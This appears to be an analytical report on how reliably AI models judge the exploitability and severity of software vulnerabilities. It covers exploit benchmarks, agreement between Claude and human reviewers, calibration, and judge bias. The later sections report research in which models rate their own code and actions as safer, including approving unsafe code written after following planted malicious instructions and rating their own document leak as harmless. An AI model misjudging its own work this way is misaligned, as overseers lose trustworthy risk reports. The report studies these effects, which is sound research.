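Some failed attempts barely test whether a flaw is exploitable. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging that a flaw wasn't. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and succeeded on seven, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. In the cases where it gave up early, its verdict was based on a brief look, much like an ordinary severity rating. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and GPT-5.5 couldn't complete any exploit attempts with OpenAI's default safety filters on. A company that tests its own software with a filtered model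 could mistake a refusal for evidence that a flaw isn't exploitable.

Carlini and colleagues' account of Mythos Preview includes three flaws for which the case against exploitability had different support:

- **FFmpeg.** The researchers' view that the 16-year-old flaw in the video library would be hard to exploit is a reasoned prediction. They don't report a failed attempt to support it.
- **A virtual machine monitor.** This kind of program keeps the customers of a cloud provider apart on a shared computer. The flaw lets one customer's machine write into the host's memory. Mythos Preview couldn't build a working exploit, but the researchers think the flaw could be one part of a larger attack. It is also easy to use for crashing the host, so it is serious even without an exploit that takes control.
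- **FreeBSD.** The researchers say that, from the source code, they might have dismissed a 17-year-old flaw in this operating system because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. Mythos Preview tried anyway and gained complete control of the server. The protection turned out not to cover that piece of code.

The FreeBSD case is a good reason to test flaws that look harmless, but models and people often decide what to test using the same kind of reasoning that makes those flaws look harmless. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux vulnerabilities and asked it to pick those that might be exploitable. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. It didn't try to exploit the other 60, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many of them it was wrong to reject.

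### How quickly "not exploitable" expires

When a model fails to exploit a flaw, a better model can succeed within months. Lee and Brumley gave models 41 known V8 flaws with all the engine's normal defences on, including its sandbox. Software checked whether the models could do 16 separate things, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. In May 2026, Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to run its own code in the main test, at an average cost of about $204 per run. None of the eight publicly available models did so in that test, although GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

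On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark. Anyone who had called the other 40 flaws safe because the public models failed on them in May would have been proved wrong within four months.

OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training. A remembered exploit still proves that the flaw is exploitable, but it is weak evidence that the model could test a new finding equally well. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this test and 42.4% on ExploitGym. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest group. Even a very strong model fails often enough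 that a team has to decide how to interpret its failures.

Attackers don't need access to the most restricted models either. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working Firefox exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, had succeeded on only four of the 898 ExploitGym tasks.

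Teams can deal with this by repeating old tests when a stronger model comes out. GPT-5.5's ExploitGym attempts cost about $35 each on average. At that price, one attempt on each of the roughly 28,000 Claude findings that had not reached a firm or maintainer by November would cost just under $1 million. This estimate is rough because many of those findings may not be memory errors and some would be much harder to test.

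It also helps to record why an attempt failed. In its logs, Mozilla found many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed. Those attempts failed for a known reason, so engineers can check whether the protection still works after each change to the code. If an attempt failed because the model ran out of time, they have nothing to check. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that block an attack from those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken as models do the tedious work quickly.

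### Flaws that don't break anything visible

Memory errors suit this kind of testing because no program should ever read or write outside its allotted memory. Logic flaws have no equivalent rule. The program runs normally but allows something its designers meant to forbid, and no tool can detect this without a description of what the program should forbid. Carlini and colleagues say they have a near-perfect method of checking findings for memory errors but not for logic flaws.

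A demonstration can prove that a program behaves a certain way without proving that the behaviour is a vulnerability. This is a problem for authorisation flaws, where a program lets someone do something they have no right to do. A model can demonstrate that one editor of a shared document can delete another editor's work, but the maintainer still has to decide whether the project intended editors to be able to do that.

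In some cases the security rule is obvious. Nobody should be able to log in as an administrator without a password, and Mythos Preview found several flaws that allowed this. A certificate-checking library should never accept a forged certificate, so the model's wolfSSL exploit was as convincing as a control-flow hijack. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Success is easy to measure because the test counts the money the model steals in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, stealing a simulated total of $35 million.

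ExploitGym measures whether a model can run its own code, and ExploitBench measures that and the steps leading up to it. Their success rates therefore don't measure how reliably models would test a flaw that exposes one customer's records to another.

### Reachability and existing controls

A model can also build a convincing exploit for code that attackers can't reach in practice. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable reports that it assigned 11 experts to test Mythos Preview for a month. Only a fraction of the model's many findings proved to be "true exposures" once the experts had checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, and whether an existing control already prevented the attack.

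Tenable doesn't publish the number of findings or the share that passed, so its result can't be compared with the benchmarks. It also sells tools for deciding which vulnerabilities matter, so it has an interest in stressing the need for that work. Still, the experts were checking whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable program, which the exploit tests leave out. ExploitGym gives the model a direct connection to the program, whereas a real attacker might first have to get through a firewall or log in to a company network.

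These checks measure local risk, so a finding that fails them may still deserve a high severity rating from the maintainer, because other users may have no firewall. A company that relies on its firewall also has to repeat the checks if it opens the affected server to the internet.

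## Claude's severity ratings compared with those of reviewers and maintainers

Since early 2026, security firms and maintainers have reviewed thousands of Claude's findings and often rated their severity themselves. Comparing their ratings with Claude's is the most direct test of how reliable Claude's are. Agreement ranges from about 50% to nearly 90%, largely because the comparisons cover different findings and some use a looser definition of agreement.

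### The figures from April to November 2026

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported on 198 findings that Anthropic's contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave 89% of them the same severity as Claude did, and 98% were within one level. The researchers wrote that if that rate held for the remaining findings, Mythos Preview had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They didn't publish a breakdown by severity level. Anthropic had sent its contractors only the bugs it considered most severe, so the 89% mainly reflects agreement at the top of the scale.

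In May, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside firms assessed nearly all of them, and Anthropic assessed the rest.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

Nearly four in ten of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical did not deserve that rating. Anthropic used this rate in its own forecast, and expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings that Claude rated high or critical to actually be that severe.

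In late summer, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings, using the findings on Anthropic's ledger that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, but it would have to be at least 117 to produce both percentages.

Those two percentages imply that the maintainers accepted between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. The share is 56% (51.3 out of 91.5) if Claude also gave a high or critical rating to every finding that the maintainers did. It is 47% (42.8 out of 91.5) if the maintainers gave a high or critical rating to all of the 8.5% of findings that Claude rated lower.

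In November, Anthropic compared Claude's severity ratings with the review firms' ratings on 1,868 findings. They matched exactly for 88.0% and were within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April.

### The November table

Anthropic published the full breakdown this time:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total | Firm agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
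| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 | 79% |

The firms accepted only 56% of Claude's critical ratings. Overall agreement is much higher because Claude rated most of these findings as high severity, and the firms nearly always accepted that rating.

When one label is this common, raters will often agree by luck. Someone who marked all 1,868 findings high without reading them would have matched the firms 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It starts from the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but handed them out at random. Claude rated 60.4% of the findings high and the firms 65.4%, so both would pick high for 0.604 × 0.654 = 39.5% of findings. The same calculation for the other three levels adds 6.3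 points, which brings chance agreement to 45.8%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually covered:

κ = (0.880 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A rater who marked everything high would score 0. Claude's kappa of 0.78 is strong, so the 88% agreement is not just due to one label being common.

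For triage, what matters is whether Claude and the firm put a finding on the same side of the cutoff. The table gives very different answers for two possible cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 1,373 of 1,430 (96%) | 1,373 of 1,411 (97%) | 0.86 |
| Critical only | 170 of 302 (56%) | 170 of 189 (90%) | 0.65 |

The 110 critical ratings that firms lowered to high wouldn't affect a team that reviews everything rated high or critical, but a team that calls engineers in at the weekend for critical flaws would do so unnecessarily almost half the time. The recall figures apply only to findings that a firm reviewed.

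Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 of the 225 mismatches and lower in 56, but the direction depended on the level Claude assigned. Firms lowered 35 of the findings it rated high and raised 14, whereas they raised 35 of those it rated medium and lowered only two. Because a critical rating can't be raised, a sample made up mostly of findings that Claude rated highly will make it look more prone to exaggeration than it is.

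Claude's rating and the firm's were at least two levels apart in 39 cases. Firms moved more of Claude's critical ratings to low (14) than to medium (8). If firms were only weighing the same facts a little differently, they should have moved more of these ratings to medium. The reviewer may instead have found a single fact that removed nearly all the danger, such as that attackers can't reach the code, but this is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish the firms' reasons. The three findings that firms raised from low to critical are harder to explain, and some may be recording errors.

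### Why May's result was so much worse

In May, reviewers confirmed 62.4% of Claude's high or critical ratings at that level. The comparable share in November's table is 96.0%.

False positives account for a small part of the gap. May's 1,752 findings include the 165 that were not vulnerabilities, which lower Claude's result. November's table covers only findings on Anthropic's ledger, so it should contain few or none that a firm rejected. Excluding the 165 raises May's result only to 1,094 of 1,587, or 68.9%.

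Most of the gap comes from findings that were real but less severe than Claude had rated them. By May, reviewers had already downgraded 493 findings from high or critical to below high. November's table covers a longer period but contains only 57 such cases (8 + 14 + 23 + 12). Unless the firms later revised their ratings, the table must be missing at least 436 of the findings downgraded by May. A table of firms' ratings wouldn't include the May findings that Anthropic assessed itself, but Anthropic says there were few of these.

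The likely reason is how Anthropic chooses what to report. In May, Anthropic said it reports "human-reviewed critical- or high-severity vulnerabilities" to maintainers. If a firm lowered a finding to medium, Anthropic had less reason to report it. Findings it doesn't plan to report don't go on the ledger, so the downgrade would be missing from the comparison. This is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't explained which reviewed findings it leaves out. The table does include 457 findings that firms rated medium or low, so such a rating doesn't always keep a finding off the ledger. But Claude had also rated 400 of those medium or low.

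Firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, more than three times the number in the table. Many of the missing findings may have matching ratings, so adding the 436 downgrades back wouldn't give a fair estimate either. Claude's ratings may also have improved, because the November figures include newer models, while the May figures cover only Mythos Preview. But better ratings on new findings wouldn't remove old downgrades from the record.

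May's 62.4% is the better guide to what a team can expect when it opens a finding rated high or critical. It counts false positives, which also take up reviewers' time, and it covers the findings that reviewers had assessed rather than only those worth reporting. April's 89% doesn't have these advantages, and Carlini and colleagues don't say whether their 198 reports included any false positives. The objection on Schneier on Security that the April figure lacked a false-alarm rate was therefore a good one, and May's update partly answered it.

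### Whether the firms saw Claude's rating first

A reviewer who knows that Claude rated a finding high may be more likely to rate it high too, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This would make Claude and the firms appear to agree more than they do.

Anthropic hasn't said whether it hides Claude's rating from the firms, but what it has published suggests that it doesn't. According to its glossary, Claude's rating is recorded on the main report for each finding before any outside review. Its May update also says that reviewers reproduce the bug and then "re-assess" its severity, which implies that they start from an existing assessment. Even if the firms never saw the rating, they knew that Anthropic was sending them the most severe findings first.

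The firms agreed with Claude often enough to raise some suspicion. They matched its severity ratings 88% of the time, whereas Wunder and colleagues' participants matched their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time. Part of the gap could be explained by the firms having the code and a detailed report to work from, and by so many findings being high severity, which makes agreement easier. But Claude can't have agreed with the firms this often unless they were much more consistent than Wunder's participants or were influenced by Claude's rating.

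Some of the disagreement may be due to random variation in Claude's ratings. Tenable ran Mythos Preview several times with the same prompt and got different severity rankings. A firm that lowered a finding from critical to high might have agreed with Claude's rating from another run.

The firms had overruled Claude hundreds of times by May, so they weren't simply copying its labels. Anthropic could measure how much Claude's rating influences reviewers by hiding it from one group and comparing their ratings with those of a group that sees it.

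### Maintainers as the yardstick

Maintainers lowered Claude's ratings far more often than one would expect from November's table. They accepted about half of its high or critical ratings in Garrity's sample, whereas firms accepted 96%. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have reasons to give low ratings, since a critical flaw reflects badly on their project and creates urgent work.

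The findings in Garrity's sample were also unusual. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 27% of all its open-source candidates in May. A maintainer's rating typically comes from a published security advisory, so the sample leans towards flaws that maintainers had dealt with by late summer.

The raters may not have used the same scale. Garrity noted in an earlier post from June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that Anthropic never names CVSS as the basis for its ratings. Claude might have chosen a level by general impression, while the firm followed its own rules and the maintainer used a CVSS score. Some of the mismatches would then come from different scales rather than mistakes.

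Garrity also used the ledger to question whether Anthropic overstates how many of the findings are real. In late summer, the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and two duplicates, compared with 202 fixed ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic counts an entry as withdrawn not just if the finding was retracted or repeated a known issue, but also if someone edited its details and so created a new entry. However, Anthropic did report lower totals in November than in October, after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others.

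Echo, which sells software supply chain security, made a smaller comparison of the same kind. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports Echo's results for the 27 findings with CVE numbers among the first 88 published advisories. The final ratings came from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
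|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's ratings | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Final ratings | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Only one of Claude's eight critical ratings held. Of all 27 ratings, 13 were right, 13 were too high and one, for a flaw in the command-line tool jq, was too low. Even with only eight critical ratings, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from November's table. If each had a 56% chance of holding, the probability that at most one would hold is under 2%. The different standard and the different selection of findings probably both contributed.

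### Temporal, MinIO and curl

Two of Echo's cases show what people knew or noticed that led them to a lower rating.

Temporal is a program that runs long automated jobs, called workflows. Teams or customers can share one installation, with separate namespaces meant to keep their work apart. Claude found that a user in one namespace could change or delete workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10.

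Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the public card for the finding, accurately describes the bug. Temporal checked the namespace's ID but not its name, and then used the name to decide where to act. Claude had worked this out by reading the code, and nobody had reproduced it by running the program. No review firm rated it either, so the largest possible downgrade, from critical to low, doesn't appear in November's table.

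NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* lists conditions that the card leaves out. The attacker needs an account with write access to a namespace on the same installation, and must know or guess the ID of each target workflow. The installation must also give its internal components authority across namespaces. These conditions make the attack much harder than "critical" suggests, but Temporal's own hosted service was also vulnerable when the attacker and victim shared a part of it.

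Temporal's CVSS version 4 score of 2.3 also depends on its view that deleting another customer's workflows does only limited damage. Under the version 3.1 formula, roughly the same answers give 4.9 (medium), and rating both the damage to data and the disruption as High gives 8.2 (high). Even 8.2 is below critical, so Claude overrated the flaw, but 2.3 is at the low end of what a rater could defend. The NVD had not added its own score, so Temporal's was the only one on record.

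Temporal probably wasn't reacting to Claude's rating, because the NVD published the CVE on 1 April and Anthropic didn't send its report until 8 May.

The second case is MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data. Claude rated a flaw in it critical, the review firm rated it high, and the maintainer rated it medium. The flaw lets an attacker read, but not change, files outside the folders MinIO is meant to use. However, the attacker must already hold the root credential for the whole cluster, which ordinary users never have.

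The strongest case for a higher rating is in GitLab's advisory database. MinIO's official container image has historically run with full administrator rights. On such a system, the attacker could read password files and login tokens belonging to other services. GitLab lists a CVSS version 4 score of 6.9, which is 0.1 below the threshold for high. Under version 3.1, the flaw would score 4.9, or 6.8 if the damage spreads beyond MinIO. All three scores are medium, so by CVSS the review firm's rating was also too high.

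Anthropic withdrew the MinIO report on 19 August. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) no longer shows the three ratings or the analysis, and gives no reason for the withdrawal. Vulners, a search site for vulnerability records, still has a copy of the original entry with all three ratings. Researchers who use only Anthropic's cards could miss this downgrade.

At curl, the main dispute was whether the findings were vulnerabilities at all. The project accepted only one of the five from Mythos Preview, as Stenberg explains in a post reproduced with daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Someone with access to the model had scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him and sent a report that called all five findings "confirmed". After several hours of work, the curl security team concluded that three were false positives, which described behaviour that curl's documentation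 already warns programmers about. The team rated the one real vulnerability as low severity.

Stenberg doesn't mention what severity the model gave the five findings, so they can't be included in the agreement figures. The scan was also run outside Anthropic's usual process, and no review firm removed false positives first. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. In curl, the model was much better at finding bugs than at judging which of them affected security.

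A cautious rater would also take curl's history into account. The project last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023, and in the two and a half years from then to May, it rated every vulnerability low or medium. A model should therefore need strong evidence to rate a new curl finding high.

### How much project rules explain

Anthropic says the review firms tend to give lower severity ratings than Claude because they take into account project-specific severity rules that Claude lacks.

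This is true in some cases. For example, a model couldn't learn from curl's code exactly where Stenberg's team sets the thresholds on its own severity scale. Help Net Security similarly attributes the downgrades to assumptions about deployment and privileges that are hard to infer from source code.

Missing rules don't explain everything, however. MinIO's code checks for the root credential before it runs the vulnerable function, so Claude could have learned from the code that an attacker needs it. The Temporal analysis mentions the internal component that makes the attack powerful, but not that some installations don't use it. curl's warnings are in public documentation. In all three cases, at least part of what lowered the rating was available to anyone who looked, and a model might miss it more because of how it judges its own work than because it lacks the rules.

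If the firms fully applied each project's rules, maintainers should also agree with the firms' ratings most of the time. At MinIO, the maintainer's rating was one level lower than the firm's. Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's ratings only with those of the firms, which accepted 96% of its high or critical ratings. A table comparing the firms' ratings with the maintainers' would show whether that figure reflects what maintainers will accept.

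Garrity suspects that Claude gives a generic rating and could do much better with instructions written by someone who knows how to score severity. That fits the benchmark results of Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose specific rules made GPT-4o much more accurate. Nobody has published the same test on a model's own findings.

### OpenAI's claim of a 90% reduction

OpenAI has tried to supply the missing context with Codex Security, a security agent that studies a project's code and writes a threat model describing what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The project's team can edit the threat model, and the agent then uses it to rate each finding by its likely effect on that system. When users change a rating, the agent can use the correction in later scans.

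In its launch announcement for Codex Security, OpenAI reported that it had cut the rate of findings with "over-reported severity" by more than 90% during the trial period, and false positives by more than 50%. If the claim is right, it is good evidence that project context fixes much of the overrating. But OpenAI gives no starting rate, so we can't tell how many findings are still overrated. If the agent overrated 40% of its findings at first, it would still overrate about 4%, or about 450 of the 11,353 high or critical findings it reported in the 30 days before launch. A starting rate of 5% would leave about 0.5%, or about 57 findings.

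OpenAI also doesn't explain who decided that a rating was too high. OpenAI's engineers, another model and users who corrected the agent could all disagree, as the firms and maintainers who reviewed Claude's findings did. Users' corrections would be especially uneven, because users don't correct findings they never open.

The announcement has no figure for findings that the agent rated too low. A developer can reduce over-rating by making a model use the top labels less often, even if its ratings become no more accurate. In November's table, Claude rated 38 findings medium or low that firms considered high or critical. Without the equivalent number for Codex Security before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made the agent's ratings more accurate or only lower.

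## Calibration, and bias when a model judges its own work

Researchers test ranking and calibration separately to find out whether a model's severity ratings have become more accurate or merely lower. A model ranks well if it rates severe findings higher than minor ones, and it is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes. Models often rank much better than they calibrate, and they can get worse at both when judging something they have just produced.

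### Right order, wrong probabilities

Suppose a model states the chance that each of 30 findings is severe, and experts later judge ten of them to be severe:

| Stated chance | Findings | Severe | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 40 points |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 40 points |

The model put the groups in the right order, but its probabilities are far too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, weighted by group size, and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. These groups are the same size, so the ECE is (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.37.

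The Brier score, which the EPSS developers also report, is the average squared error of the stated chances. Here it is 0.32. Giving all 30 findings a one-in-three chance would produce a better score, 0.22. If the team replaces the stated chances with the actual shares (60%, 30% and 10%), the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.18.

A team with time to read exactly ten findings would pick the same ten before and after this correction. A team that reads any finding with more than a 33% chance of being severe would read all 30 before the correction and only ten after it. Calibration therefore matters most to teams that set their cutoff by weighing the effort of reading a finding against the risk of skipping a severe one.

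The Brier skill score compares a model with the constant guess. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the guess's, so 0 means the model does no better than that guess. In the example, it rises from about −0.4 to 0.19. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) converted models' uncertainty into probabilities that their code would run correctly. Recalibration greatly reduced the Brier scores, but the skill scores stayed close to zero, so the corrected probabilities were hardly better than giving the average pass rate every time.

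### Testing a severity label

A label such as "high" isn't a probability, so it can't go straight into either formula. But once reviewers have checked enough findings, a team can use each label's track record as its probability. In Anthropic's November table, review firms rated 97% of Claude's "high" findings as high or critical, compared with 93% of its "critical" findings and 9% of its "medium" or "low" findings. For a team with a cutoff at high, Claude's "critical" was therefore slightly weaker evidence than its "high".

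The model's track record also has to hold for the next batch of findings. Claude's record differed widely between the May and November figures, probably because Anthropic selected the findings differently. Another team therefore can't rely on either record unless it selects findings in a similar way. The team should also have the model rate some findings several times, since ratings can vary from run to run.

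*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) argues that labels without probabilities lead to two kinds of error. In its hypothetical examples, a model rates a database attack that extracted no data as critical, and rates a leak of administrator passwords as low because someone recorded the evidence in the wrong field. The paper proposes calibrated probabilities as the remedy for both. They might prevent the first error, but a model that isn't given the evidence of the leak can't rate its severity reliably, however well calibrated the model is on average.

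Asking a model for words such as "likely" doesn't solve the problem either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models' words for likelihood match actual probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration (higher is better), two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the researchers judged the other models miscalibrated. When models had to describe how uncertain an estimate was, none scored above 0.40.

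### Calibration on security questions

Few researchers have tested calibration on severity itself. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that few reported calibration, even though EPSS provides calibrated probabilities for comparison. No study ran a controlled comparison with human analysts that used the analysts' decisions as the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as whether code contains a vulnerability at all.

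Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked that question about C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, a program that emulates computers. They trained seven small, mostly older models on the task and tested them on 2,732 functions. The models were right 60% to 64% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right about 54% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether 13 measures of uncertainty could show which answers to trust and which to send to a person for review. Sending the least certain answers for review helped at first, but the benefit levelled off and became unstable when only the most confident answers remained, which are the ones a team would be most likely to accept without review. Three standard recalibration methods often improved the calibration scores but didn't consistently help decide which answers to trust. Such methods mostly adjust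 the probabilities without changing their order, so a confident mistake that ranked above a correct answer usually still does.

The same pattern appears outside security. Cruz and colleagues found in 2024 that language models gave poorly calibrated risk scores on US census data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) confirmed the result on a wider range of tasks. The models' probabilities were often consistently too high or consistently too low, even when the ranking was good. A team can correct that kind of error fairly easily if it has enough reviewed cases.

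In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked models how confident they were that their own code was secure. The researchers used 100 small Python tasks, with 12,000 samples per model, and 125 tasks in which the model had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. They then ran the code and tried to exploit it. "False trust" is the share of all samples that failed the test even though the model had called them secure with at least 80% confidence.

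| Model | ECE, small tasks | ECE, real projects | False trust, small tasks | False trust, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 | 9% | 74% |

The results for real projects are alarming, but they measure more than overconfidence about security, because the researchers counted code that failed its ordinary tests as insecure even if it had no vulnerability. A model that wrote a harmless but broken patch would therefore look overconfident about security. The three models are also less capable than those companies now use to search for vulnerabilities.

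Models can state accurate probabilities about security when they have the right evidence. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of five copies of a model, each playing a different expert, to estimate how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result from a published benchmark and showed the panel the rest. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expected calibration errors of only 0.016 to 0.041. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates no longer tracked the true results. The panellists were also overconfident, as their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

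Estimating an average over many attempts, with similar agents' results for comparison, is much easier than judging one new flaw. But researchers could use a similar experiment to test severity ratings. They could add or remove facts, such as whether a server requires a login, and check whether the stated probability changes as it should.

### What training and reasoning change

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and be helpful. The second stage tends to damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the second stage, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format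 raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

One likely cause, suggested by earlier research, is that the software used to reward good answers during training gives higher rewards to confident ones, whether or not they are right. The experiment didn't include security questions, so the size of the effect on severity ratings is unknown.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. In one test, Siddiq and colleagues had models list possible vulnerabilities before stating their confidence. With randomness turned off, this raised expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.46 to 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini and from about 0.25 to 0.70 for Gemini. With more randomness, ECE was 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for Gemini. These are older models, and nobody has published a comparable test of how reasoning affects the calibration of severity ratings.

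### Self-attribution bias

A model also judges some things differently when they appear to be its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. The models wrote code or took actions such as forwarding emails, then rated how correct or risky these were. The researchers compared three ways of asking:

- In a new conversation, the user shows the model a piece of code or an action and asks for a rating.
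- In the same reply, the model produces the code and rates it.
- In a follow-up question, the user asks the model to rate what appears in its previous reply.

Models tended to rate the same content as safer or more correct in the second and third formats. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve unsafe code that they wrote after reading malicious instructions planted in a project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a milder example in which models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

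The bias also made it harder for models to tell good code from bad. The researchers tested this on real programming problems, running each project's tests to see which patches worked. They measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a working patch is rated higher than a failing one. Random ratings would score 0.5.

| Patch being rated | New conversation | Same reply | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
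| The model's own, just written | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| A fixed patch from elsewhere | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means the model orders about 11 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of one. Its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, so lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't correct the order. The paper is unclear about which model produced the 0.89. The text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

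The second row shows why ordinary tests miss the effect. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples because they can check the answers once and reuse them. Even when the researchers inserted a patch from a fixed set into the model's side of the conversation, the rating stayed accurate. The effect was strong only for patches the model had written itself. A developer who tested on the fixed set would expect an AUROC of 0.99, choose a cutoff to suit it, and then get 0.89 in use.

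Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code didn't either, and average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they didn't test long sessions, which are common in vulnerability searches.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias in factual questions. They put the same answer in either the model's side of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. Across the six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was on the model's side, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher. In both cases, the difference was largest when models chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high",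 the format most like a severity rating.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from other models. It became a prominent concern in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The paper reports that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing, and that models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more.

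A model may also score its own output higher because that output is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing each score with a separate, trusted judgement of quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that can't answer a question is also poor at judging other answers to it, and its mistakes can look like favouritism. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

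*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes that result very differently, as showing that judges' uncertainty explains almost 90% of self-preference. Its own experiment is easier to interpret. Ten models each picked sets of 20 ingredients for a story from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a choice. When the models scored the sets without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. But nearly every other judge also gave some of those sets high scores. After the researchers adjusted for quality and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

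A bias returned when the sets were labeled. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, even when the label was false. Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author made little difference, but the two results aren't far apart, since 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is equivalent to about 0.7 on a ten-point scale. Judging a story idea is also more subjective than judging code, which probably gives a label more influence.

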